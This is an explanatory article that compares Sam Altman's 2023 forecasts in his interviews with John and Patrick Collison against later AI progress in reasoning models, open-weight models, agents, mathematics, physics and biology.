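# Sam Altman's May 2023 interviews with Patrick and John Collison: what he forecast about AI and what followed

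## The two interviews of May 2023 and their setting

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In May 2023 he gave two public interviews to the brothers who founded Stripe, a company that handles payments for online businesses. John Collison, Stripe's president, interviewed him in San Francisco at Stripe Sessions, the company's annual conference (the Stripe interview). Six days later Patrick Collison, Stripe's chief executive, interviewed him for the Sohn Investment Conference, an event for investors that raises money for scientific research (the Sohn interview). Most of Altman's forecasts about the pace of AI, its uses in science and its dangers come from the Sohn interview.

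The Stripe interview took place on Wednesday 3 May. Stripe lists it as "Sam Altman in conversation with John Collison" without a date, but *Open AI CEO says era of remote work is over* (Sengupta, 2023), a report of 4 May, says the session was on Wednesday. *May 2023 Summaries* (Plushcap, 2023) also dates Stripe's blog post about the conference 3 May. This was the first Sessions since 2019 open to in-person attendance, and roughly 3,000 people attended in person, according to *May Stripe Developer Digest* (Gehrig).

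Patrick Collison conducted the Sohn interview on 9 May 2023, according to the description of the video, Sohn Conference Foundation's *Sohn 2023* (2023). The foundation posted the recording on 10 May. The description does not give a location, but Collison referred to the philanthropists "on this call", which suggests that the two men and their audience met by video link.

Altman returned to Stripe Sessions in San Francisco on 29 April 2026 for a conversation with Patrick Collison (the 2026 interview), replacing his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman at short notice. The transcript, Stripe's *A conversation with Sam Altman*, records his later views on several of the subjects discussed in May 2023.

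### What Altman told John Collison

According to Stripe's one-sentence summary of the Stripe interview, Altman shared his optimism about the future of AI and his favourite uses of GPT, the family of language models that powers ChatGPT. He explained how OpenAI operates differently from most startups, why the high stakes of AI make it a collaborative industry, and why he would no longer take the advice he used to give at Y Combinator, the startup accelerator he ran before OpenAI. The summary is the only available source for what he said in this interview about how fast AI would advance, and it contains no forecast.

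*Sam Altman lists the startup rules ChatGPT maker OpenAI broke* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Altman told John Collison OpenAI "went against all of the YC advice". The company had taken four and a half years to launch a product, and had built a technology without knowing who would buy it or what for. Some potential investors told Altman this was the wrong approach, and he replied that they need not invest. By May 2023 other investors had valued OpenAI at nearly $30 billion. Three days after the interview, Altman added on Twitter that ChatGPT had no social features and no built-in way to spread from user to user, and that he was seriously questioning his years of advice to founders.

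In that exchange, Altman forecast that OpenAI would be the most capital-intensive startup in Silicon Valley's history. In the 2026 interview he went further, calling the effort to build computing capacity for AI the most expensive infrastructure project the world had ever undertaken.

When Patrick Collison asked Altman at Sohn whether more founders should experiment with unusual corporate structures (OpenAI had a nonprofit parent and a complicated deal with Microsoft), Altman advised against it. He had found the experience unpleasant and time-consuming, and he thought founders should save their inventiveness for products and science. He was more willing to generalise from his experience with funding. The four companies that took up most of his attention had each raised at least $100 million before they had any product, and he thought Silicon Valley had forgotten how to make bets of that kind.

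The Sohn interview also gives some idea of the "favorite GPT use cases" in Stripe's summary. Altman told Patrick Collison that he used ChatGPT mostly for summarising. He pasted in batches of email and Slack messages because he could not otherwise keep up with them. It is unclear from Stripe's summary whether he had given John Collison the same answer the week before.

The Stripe interview made headlines for Altman's comments on remote work, which had little to do with AI. He said that one of the technology industry's worst mistakes in a long time was believing that everyone could work remotely forever without losing creativity. "The experiment on that is over," he said, as quoted by Mollman (2023) in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says the remote work ‘experiment’ was a mistake*. He added that the technology was not yet good enough, particularly for startups. He argued that the more fragile and uncertain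 a set of ideas is, the more time people need together in person to work it out.

Altman's claim was narrower than the headlines suggested. Singh (2023), in *ChatGPT-maker Sam Altman says era of remote work is over*, also cited an earlier tweet in which Altman wrote that some of OpenAI's best people worked remotely and that the company would always support this. Tech.co's *OpenAI CEO Blames Remote Work for 'Loss of Creativity'* objected that video calls and project software had held up well through the pandemic. Mollman cited a Pew survey in which 56% of respondents said that working from home helped them get their work done and meet deadlines. Neither point quite answers Altman's argument, which was about small teams that do not yet know what they are making. When critics on Twitter and elsewhere attacked him, he replied that hybrid work was best, according to the headline summary in Business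 Today's *'How many hours does Sam Altman sit in traffic?'* (2023). In late October, Mollman (2023) reported in *OpenAI seals deal for San Francisco office space* that OpenAI had signed a very large lease in the city.

Altman may also have talked about AI's dangers at Stripe Sessions. Singh's report of the session quotes him as saying that AI needs "extreme seriousness" because it might carry an "existential risk", meaning a risk to humanity's survival. Singh does not say outright that Altman made this remark to John Collison, but he probably did, since Sengupta also reports that Altman discussed concerns about the technology. The remark is too short to add much to what he said at Sohn.

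### The spring of 2023

When Altman sat down with John Collison, ChatGPT had been public for five months and GPT-4, the much stronger model that OpenAI announced on 14 March, for seven weeks. In the 2026 interview, Altman recalled that OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 about eight months before its release, and that almost nobody outside the company knew. Staff had no outside reaction to check their excitement against, and wondered whether they had talked each other into a "collective psychosis". By May 2023, Altman had had access to the model for roughly ten months, and his listeners for two at most. This helps explain his confidence, and it also meant that his audience of investors had little way to judge whether he was right.

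Alarm about AI was rising in the same weeks. Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others had called in an open letter for a six-month moratorium on developing the next generation of systems, warning of "potentially catastrophic effects on society". In the week of the Stripe interview, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google to speak freely about the dangers, and the White House called in the heads of the leading AI companies, including Altman. On 30 May, three weeks after the Sohn interview, Altman signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, on reducing the risk of extinction from AI. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, contrasted the statement's brevity with the earlier letter.

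### How a model like GPT-4 works

To follow several of Altman's answers at Sohn, a listener needs to know how companies build large language models. A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation, using a vast number of adjustable values called parameters. Training sets the parameters. In the first and longest stage, the model processes an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and at every point assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program then calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is large if that probability was low and almost zero if it was close to one. After each batch of text, the program adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller.

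A model at this stage can continue almost any text, but it is awkward to use because a question is just more text to continue. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes it more useful. People compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the one they prefer. Engineers train a second model to predict these preferences, then adjust the first so that its answers score well with the second. RLHF therefore depends on who does the marking. Patrick Collison asked whether GPT-4 would be smarter if Altman had done all of it himself. Altman replied that OpenAI now needed smart experts to give feedback in some fields, and that he expected companies to compete for good graduate students. He did not know whether it would take one or ten thousand of them. He also admitted that OpenAI understood this stage less well than the first and might be damaging the model with it more than the company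 realised.

Patrick Collison asked Altman whether he would rather make training ten times more efficient or inference, which is running the finished model to answer users. The company pays for training once per model and for inference every time someone asks a question. Altman said he would choose inference if forced to, but he thought the right quantity to minimise was the total computation used to train a model and run it over its lifetime. Suppose a popular model uses nine times as much computation in answering questions as it did in training. A tenfold improvement in inference then cuts the total by 81%, and the same improvement in training cuts it by 9%. Altman expected inference to be the larger part if OpenAI did its job well, meaning that a great many people would use its models.

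### Friends, investors and customers

Altman had invested in Stripe, and Stripe did business with OpenAI. Graham Duncan, the Sohn foundation's chair, said in his introduction that Altman and Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, had written the first two cheques to Stripe. In the 2026 interview, Patrick Collison first called Altman perhaps the second or third investor, then recalled that Altman and Paul Graham had handed over their cheques at the same time in the same kitchen. Brockman was a very early employee of Stripe before he helped to found OpenAI.

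The commercial tie was newer. On 15 March 2023, the day after GPT-4's release, OpenAI and Stripe announced that each would use the other's products. Under the terms reported in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Stripe ink technology partnership* (2023), OpenAI would use Stripe to take payments for ChatGPT Plus, its $20-a-month subscription, and for its image generator, DALL·E, and would use Stripe's software for sales tax and accounting. Stripe would build GPT-4 into its own services, starting with a tool that answers programmers' questions about its technical documentation. According to Ellie Duncan's *OpenAI chooses Stripe to power payments for ChatGPT Plus and DALL·E* (2023), Stripe had been testing the model since January and had 14 prototypes under way by the announcement. Reuters' *Fintech startup Stripe integrating OpenAI's new GPT-4* (2023) counted Stripe's integration among the first known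 uses of GPT-4 by another company.

In 2026, Altman said that as OpenAI grew, it paid Stripe more. He called Stripe's help at the launch of ChatGPT "extremely critical" and doubted that anyone else could have handled such fast growth.

So both brothers were interviewing an early backer who was also a customer, and whose success would bring their company revenue. Duncan disclosed the investment to the Sohn audience in the introduction, but nobody mentioned the payments deal in the conversation. Altman had his own interest in speaking to that audience, because the company he ran needed extraordinary amounts of capital and they had capital to invest. None of this makes his forecasts wrong, and Patrick Collison did raise some of the sceptics' objections, including that the supply of training text might run out and that China would ignore any international agreement. But the interview was friendly,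 and he seldom held Altman to a date or a number.

### How far to trust the transcripts

The Stripe interview is available mainly through reporters' quotations, which agree closely where they overlap. Mollman and Tech.co print the same words on remote work, and Singh's version differs only in small corrections to the grammar. For the 2026 interview, Stripe published a transcript that names the speakers. It is generally good, but at one point Altman appears to call revenue "rampant", where he surely said that it was ramping up. SiliconANGLE (2026), which dates the session to the Wednesday of that week, also quotes him as feeling that "we're on somewhat of a takeoff" in AI, where Stripe's transcript has "we are somehow in the takeoff". SiliconANGLE's wording is a little more cautious, and only the recording can show which he said.

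The Sohn interview needs the most care because the available full text is a machine transcript by the speech-recognition company AssemblyAI. Some of its errors are harmless, such as "Patrick Carlson" for Patrick Collison and "Son", "Zone" and "Sewing" for the Sohn conference. More seriously, it does not mark who is speaking and sometimes runs two people's words together. In the passage on economic growth, one sentence starts as Altman's answer and ends as Collison's next question, about whether AI will at first demand huge amounts of capital. A hasty reader would credit Altman with a view that he goes on to reject. Anyone quoting the interview should therefore check the words against the foundation's video.

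The oddest error in the machine transcript is in a question about whether AI models would keep improving. In the transcript, Collison wonders what people would conclude "if we end up in the world where we ask them toad soon". "Ask them toad" is evidently "asymptote", and he was asking what the cause would be if progress levelled off.

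## Whether progress would stall

At Sohn, Patrick Collison thought it unlikely that progress would level off soon, but he asked whether the most likely cause, if it did, would be a shortage of data or of computing power. Altman said he really did not think it would happen. If it did, he expected the cause to be "something fundamental about our current architectures", in the words of AssemblyAI's transcript, that was not yet obvious. A model's architecture is the arrangement of calculations inside it, and GPT-4 uses one called the transformer.

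Altman's idea was that progress might stall if engineers could never make the systems robust. The models would then not stay on track, reason dependably or recognise their own mistakes, and so would not discover much that was new. He added that he had no reason to believe in such a barrier. Small error rates matter in long tasks. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a hundred steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure is about 90%. A model that can find and repair its own mistakes may do well even at 99%.

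Collison then raised the data problem. Developers were already training on roughly all the text on the internet, and they could not find a hundred times more. Altman accepted this. The "naive plan" of scaling up a transformer on internet text "will run out, but that's not the plan", he said. OpenAI would need new techniques "for sure", and he was counting on synthetic data (training material that AI models write) and feedback from experts. He also wondered how much of that feedback a model could eventually supply itself.

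Altman gave no date or measure for his forecast. But Collison had asked about a plateau arriving "soon", so a couple of years without better models would have been strong evidence against Altman's answer.

### The "synthetic data event horizon"

Altman thought synthetic data would work only once a model was smart enough to make good data, a point he called the "synthetic data event horizon". He did not explain why, but a model that trains on an unsorted sample of its own answers learns to repeat those answers, including the mistakes. A successor improves only if something first raises the quality of the sample, usually by picking out the good answers. This works only if the model already gives enough good answers to pick from.

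As an invented example, suppose a filter keeps 90% of a model's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. If the model is right 60% of the time, the filter keeps 54 right answers and 8 wrong ones out of every 100, so 87% of the new training data is correct. If the model is right only 5% of the time, the same filter keeps 4 or 5 right answers and 19 wrong ones. About four-fifths of that data is wrong, and mixing it with human-written text would probably do harm. A weak model is also likely to judge its own answers poorly, so in practice the filter would be worse too.

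Collison also asked whether GPT-4 was less capable than it looked because it was overfit, meaning that it had learned its training examples too closely and would do worse on new ones. He mentioned the comparison between its results on older and newer problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. If GPT-4 had mostly memorized answers, it would struggle to write good new ones to train a successor. Altman thought the model was not significantly overfit after the first stage of training.

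### Reasoning models, 2024 and 2025

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, got little attention outside the field, although it pointed the way to what followed. Collison asked whether something similar was happening in 2023. Altman could not name anything already released, but he said OpenAI was working on several things that might qualify "if they come together". He hoped to have an example by the end of that year or in 2024.

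OpenAI released the best candidate in September 2024. Its o1-preview and o1-mini were the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, try different approaches and go back when one fails. They were therefore aimed at the weakness Altman had named at Sohn. OpenAI published little about how it trained them. The Chinese company DeepSeek explained much more about how it had trained R1, an open-weight reasoning model it released in January 2025.

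DeepSeek's method relies on problems whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics question with a known result or code that must pass tests. The model makes a batch of attempts at each problem. The program scores each attempt, and training makes attempts that score above the batch's average more likely and those below it less likely. If right answers score 1, wrong answers score 0, and 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25. Each right attempt is then 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. If all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

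This is a more precise version of Altman's event horizon. A model with a one-in-ten chance on each attempt has about an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 tries, compared with 0.16% for a model with a one-in-10,000 chance. Once a model is good enough to succeed occasionally, it can produce its own training material, and the main constraint becomes the supply of problems with checkable answers rather than internet text. DeepSeek also trained smaller models on R1's written solutions, a clear example of using synthetic data. R1 is a transformer, like GPT-4, so this advance did not need a new architecture.

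The change is clear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles by combining many tests into one score. Epoch found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first o1 models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. It puts the GPT-4 of March 2023 at about 126 and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship chat model, at about 129. Someone who looked only at OpenAI's chat models in the autumn of 2024 could reasonably have thought that the plateau had arrived. The full o1, released a month after that version of GPT-4o, scored about 143.

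Altman was right that internet text alone would not be enough and that a new technique would take over. It is harder to judge how much the older approach had slowed, because the companies moved effort and computing power into reasoning models once those worked. He gave a date for the GPT-2 moment he hoped for, but did not say what would count as one. The o1 models fall within his timeframe and, in hindsight, look like a good fit.

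Reasoning models also strengthened the case for his choice of a tenfold gain in inference efficiency over the same gain in training. At Sohn he had said the answer depended on how important synthetic data turned out to be. A company has to run a model to produce synthetic data or the batches of attempts in DeepSeek's method, so more efficient inference also reduces the computation needed for training. Longer answers make inference efficiency more valuable too. The model in the earlier example uses 9 units of computation in answering questions for every 1 in training. If it reasons at ten times the length, the 9 units become 90. A tenfold gain in inference efficiency then cuts the total from 91 units to 10, while the same gain in training cuts it only to 90.1.

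Altman's choice was a preference, so it cannot be scored. His underlying expectation that inference would make up most of the cost could be scored only with OpenAI's records of its computing use. In the 2026 interview, he described the company's next task as building a "mega-scale token factory for the world". He said that OpenAI was getting far more out of each chip than he had expected, and that demand rose more than proportionally as the price fell.

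### How far open models trailed

Altman's forecast about open models was more definite and more wrong. When Collison asked how good they would be in a year, Altman said he expected them to be very capable but "a couple of years behind, maybe", with the companies that owned giant computer clusters "fairly far ahead".

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days each major open-weight model came out after the first public closed model with an equal or better score. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, was 71 days behind, and R1 was 130 days behind. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag at three months on its own index, and its later estimate, for the period since January 2026, is four months. Raschka's latest figure, for 3 December 2026, is 93 days for the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot. The best American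 one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other tests give longer lags. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't train on because they can't see the questions. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in hacking and computer security at six to seven months as of October 2026. Britain's state AI testing institute found a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). All these estimates count from a closed model's public release, and companies often have their models for some time before that. Adding the eight months OpenAI had GPT-4 before releasing it to Epoch's four-month estimate would bring the lag to only a year.

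In Altman's defense, he was guessing about a field that then moved more slowly, so a gap of a given size took longer to close. Epoch's four-month gap corresponds to 8 points on its index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take sixteen months. Altman also foresaw that Meta, whose AI strategy he called "confused at best", would become a serious competitor. Epoch scores Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, at 155, close to the 156 it gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 from the same month. But Epoch lists Muse Spark as a closed model, available only through Meta's own service.

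He did not foresee where the best open models would come from. When Collison asked how much important AI research came out of China, Altman said that not very much of it was visible from outside. Many people suspected that Chinese researchers were holding back their best work, but he did not trust his own intuitions and felt "confused". The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model, twenty months later.

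Collison also relayed AI entrepreneur David Luan's argument that a pretty good model might be enough for most useful work. Altman agreed that smaller open models would be enough for "many super economically valuable things", but reserved the hardest problems, such as inventing superintelligence or curing cancer, for the biggest models. "Many" is too vague to score, but later evidence mostly supports him, with a delay. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They think the open models of mid-2026 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic's annual revenue past $65 billion. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on a different index, at 60% of the price.

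The word "smaller" no longer describes all open models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 has 2.4 trillion, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026). Anyone can download them, but running them takes a lot of hardware. In the 2026 interview, Altman said most customers still wanted the smartest models available, though he expected demand for open models to grow faster.

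### An assistant that runs the whole computer

When Collison asked which product he wished existed, Altman described an assistant that would control his entire computer. It would read his Slack messages, email, texts and enormous to-do lists, and "just kind of do most of my work". Altman was expressing a wish rather than making a forecast, although Collison had asked for something that current or imminent models could make possible. At the time, Altman only occasionally used the plugins that let ChatGPT browse the web or run code.

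Three years later he had something close to it. In the 2026 interview he said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would be his main way of using a computer. He had built an app to deal with the many messages he woke up to every morning, first with another agent called OpenClaw and then with Codex. For work other than coding, though, he thought Codex was only about 10% of the way to OpenAI's goal. He found it "very broken" to watch an agent click around a screen designed for people, and he said he still did not quite trust agents to manage what he asked.

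How far people should trust AI models bears directly on the one cause of a plateau that Altman had taken seriously. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced a common measure. It timed skilled people on software tasks, then found the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This was about 110 minutes for o3, OpenAI's reasoning model of April 2025, and around 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, according to Mozilla. That is a large gain in ten months, but a model that fails half the time still needs someone to check its work.

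OpenAI has published figures on its own researchers' use of agents. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The sequel of 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates how often agents finish without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

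| Work given to agents | Earlier estimate | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code to run and serve models | – | 25% (August to October) |

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise does not measure ability alone. The true improvement would be larger than it looks if they had started assigning harder work, and smaller if they had learned which jobs to avoid. An agent that fails at more than half of the jobs that take a person an afternoon is not robust in the sense Altman meant at Sohn. But the success rate for those jobs doubled in seven months, which suggests there is no fundamental barrier. The last step in his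 argument, that unreliable models could not find new knowledge, has already proved wrong, since AI systems had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems by October 2026.

### The threshold and the "takeoff"

Collison opened the 2026 interview by half-joking that Stripe had decided the singularity, the point at which technological change becomes too fast to foresee, had begun on 1 January, which made 29 April day 119. According to Stripe's transcript, Altman said, "It does feel like we are somehow in the takeoff."

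He traced this feeling to a threshold the models had crossed in late 2025 or very early 2026, above all in coding. Several companies' models had crossed it at about the same time, and people at OpenAI had wondered why. Altman's best guess was stronger reasoning, more data and a longer record of where people found the models useful for code. He also thought it was easier to do something once others had shown it was possible. He had two turning points of his own with Codex, one with GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and a bigger one with GPT-5.5 in the weeks before the interview. He called the threshold subjective and said he could not explain why it had come with one model rather than another, just as he could not explain why ChatGPT had taken off with GPT-3.5.

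On Epoch AI's scale, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, GPT-5.2 about 154 in December and GPT-5.5 about 158 in April. Scores rose about 4 points in the first four months and between 4 and 5 in the next four and a half. Epoch's margins of error are several points wide, but the scores show no leap at the turn of the year. Abilities seem to have risen at much the same pace as before until the agents failed rarely enough to be worth using, and then a great many people started using them at once.

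"Takeoff" is too vague to score, and forecasters often use it for something more drastic than a surge in useful coding tools. In AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in 2025, it runs from the full automation of coding to superintelligence within a single year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would put that takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July they revised the pace to about 75%. By their definition, Altman spoke too soon. He also hedged in the same conversation, saying that OpenAI had a clear idea of its products for about two years ahead and a much hazier one after that.

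### Altman among other forecasters

Most people who put numbers on AI progress in this period guessed too low. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress. The heads of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. A reader who expected what they promised within six months to take six to eighteen would have done well.

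Todd's own record shows how the error arose. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 23% of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming, by the end of 2026. That was well above the average forecast, but models reached 53% a year early. He did better at predicting the length of software task that models could complete 80% of the time. Most forecasters expected three hours by the end of 2026, and models reached that in April. Todd had predicted six hours, which looked about right in October.

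He blames two mistakes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one. He also assumed that benchmark scores rise in a straight line. A rise from 2% to 4% doubles the score, so the equivalent rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%.

Todd made five formal forecasts, too few to prove much about his skill, and he had argued for fast progress before he began scoring anyone. He also did not grade what Altman said in 2023. Altman's answer about a plateau holds up well beside the forecasts Todd did grade, but it was less risky because he didn't say what level a model would reach by a given date. Where he did give a number, for the lag of open models, he expected too little from his competitors. The superforecasters also expected too little, while Todd found a different mistake among company heads.

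## AI in science and the economy

At Sohn, Patrick Collison asked Altman whether AI had an obvious use in science that nobody seemed to be pursuing. Altman said there was "a boring one and an exciting one". The boring one was to make each scientist three, five or ten times faster by building very good tools, like the assistant he wanted for his own computer. He thought these tools would raise the rate of discovery a lot, even though they would do no science themselves.

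In the exciting scenario, a similar system would read all the literature, think of new ideas and run limited tests in simulation. It would then email a scientist to ask for an experiment in the "wet lab", a laboratory that handles chemicals and living material. Altman thought this would "probably make real progress".

Collison then asked whether general-purpose or specialised models would be more useful to science. In his description, a general-purpose model works a little like a human scientist, by reading and reasoning. A specialised model learns from one kind of data and does something no human does, such as predicting how accurate a gene edit will be. Altman said he really didn't know. He did not think he understood the process of science, or how great scientists work, well enough to give even a rough opinion. But he said that if developers could build models that were "really great at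 reasoning", the models should make some scientific leaps by themselves. Earlier in the interview he had said that the biggest models would be the ones to cure cancer or discover new physics.

By the 2026 interview, reasoning models had been on sale for a year and a half. According to Stripe's transcript, Altman said that excellent scientists were reporting better ideas with the newest models, and that these models could make "some small but important discoveries". He still described a decade of science in a year as a hope, and he expected automated laboratories "eventually". Within a month, "small" was no longer accurate for mathematics.

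### Mathematics

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n. For any fixed exponent above 1, such as 1.01, it should stay below n raised to that exponent once n is large enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed exponent above 1, ever larger arrangements of points exceed that limit. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

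By July, a counterexample that came out of work with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point of a space to another point. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volume near a point. The conjecture says that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the first. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force was very unlikely to find it. A reader can check it by calculating the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place.

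In August, AI's greatest mathematical successes still came from questions Erdős had posed, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). That changed on 8 September, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth. OpenAI proved that such a flow can break down in finite time. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reported the day after the announcement that the company had written out the whole result in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

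On 6 October OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer call normal for research mathematics. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems and got a result on roughly 9% of them. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, which they very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

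A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was 167 years old, followed on 20 November. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which extends the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … to complex numbers. It states that, apart from a well-understood set of exceptions, every point where the function equals zero has a real part of exactly one half. This limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be distributed, because it keeps the count of primes below x within roughly √x times log x of a standard estimate. In August, Anthropic's model Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had found a new related result in the attempt. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, then found a proof with internal Claude models.

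Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than humans have ever written (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. Alpöge also tried to produce a version for human readers, but it passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but nobody can yet explain why.

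*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to early December, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This is evidence against the suspicion, held by some people, that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, which need only one lucky find.

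Altman's claim that models good at reasoning would make scientific leaps has therefore come true in mathematics. General-purpose models did the work, and the best results came from the biggest companies, much as he expected. People still chose most of the problems. Practical benefits have not followed yet, and Aaronson knew of no direct application for any of the October results (*The Mathocalypse*, 2026). One result is a new algorithm for the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. The algorithm replaces a factor of log n in the running time with log n to the power 0.9999999999999. For a billion data points, that shortens the running time by about one part in three trillion, ignoring everything else that affects it. Aaronson still expects some of the ideas to prove useful once people understand them.

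### Physics

In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao et al., 2025) reported that AI models could not solve most of its research-level problems. Twenty months later, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) found that the best model solved nearly every problem it was given.

The team asked specialists for the hardest problems they could think of that had a checkable answer and no published solution. Many contributors adapted a calculation from one of their own recent papers, for example by moving it from five dimensions to four. A world expert would need about a day or less for a typical problem, and a physicist from a neighbouring field much longer. The team required numerical answers that nobody could guess, so that marking could be automatic. Five AI agents each attempted all 50 problems twice without hints, once with web search and once without it.

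| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, Astra cost $2.33 a problem. It failed only one, which required finding the equation behind a given curve, and no other model solved that either. The team at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, then found that Astra was right and the experts' solutions contained subtle errors. Scores barely changed without web search, so the models seem to have memorised much of the physics literature. For this part of a physicist's job, the gain is well beyond the factor of ten in Altman's boring route.

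A second test from the same month gives lower scores. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to derive published results and to work out what follows when the theoretical conditions change. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 68% on the first task and from 19% to 74% on the second. Marking may explain part of the difference between the two tests. *PHYRD* scores the steps of each solution and found conceptual errors and missing arguments, while Chandra and colleagues check only the final number.

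Neither test requires the "new physics" Altman talked about at Sohn. Chandra and colleagues say that autonomous agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. In their view, a physicist has to build a theory, find the right question about it and turn that question into a calculation, and agents excel only at solving the calculation. The team also finds agents poor at replacing a problem that is too hard with a simpler one that is just as interesting. When asked for new problems, agents focus on details that people find dull. The team presents these as impressions from experience, which it could not quantify.

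### Biology and medicine

Robin, a system of AI agents from the San Francisco nonprofit FutureHouse, closely matches the route Altman found exciting. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin searched the literature and proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. It suggested drugs that might do this, people tested them on cells in the laboratory, and Robin analysed the data and chose the next round of tests. It settled on ripasudil, which doctors already use for another eye disease. Robin then proposed measuring gene activity, and that experiment pointed to a gene that helps cells pump out fats. Ripasudil is a promising candidate, but tests on cells can't show whether it would save anyone's sight.

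A system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden needs less human help. It combines language models and automated reasoning with Eve, a laboratory robot designed for drug discovery. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, says that the system can choose questions about brewer's yeast, recommend experiments and evaluate the results. Chalmers reports that it has made new biological discoveries, though work on yeast is far from use in patients. The automated laboratories that Altman expected "eventually" have begun to appear. The title of Sisson (2026), *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, suggests that they still need human supervision.

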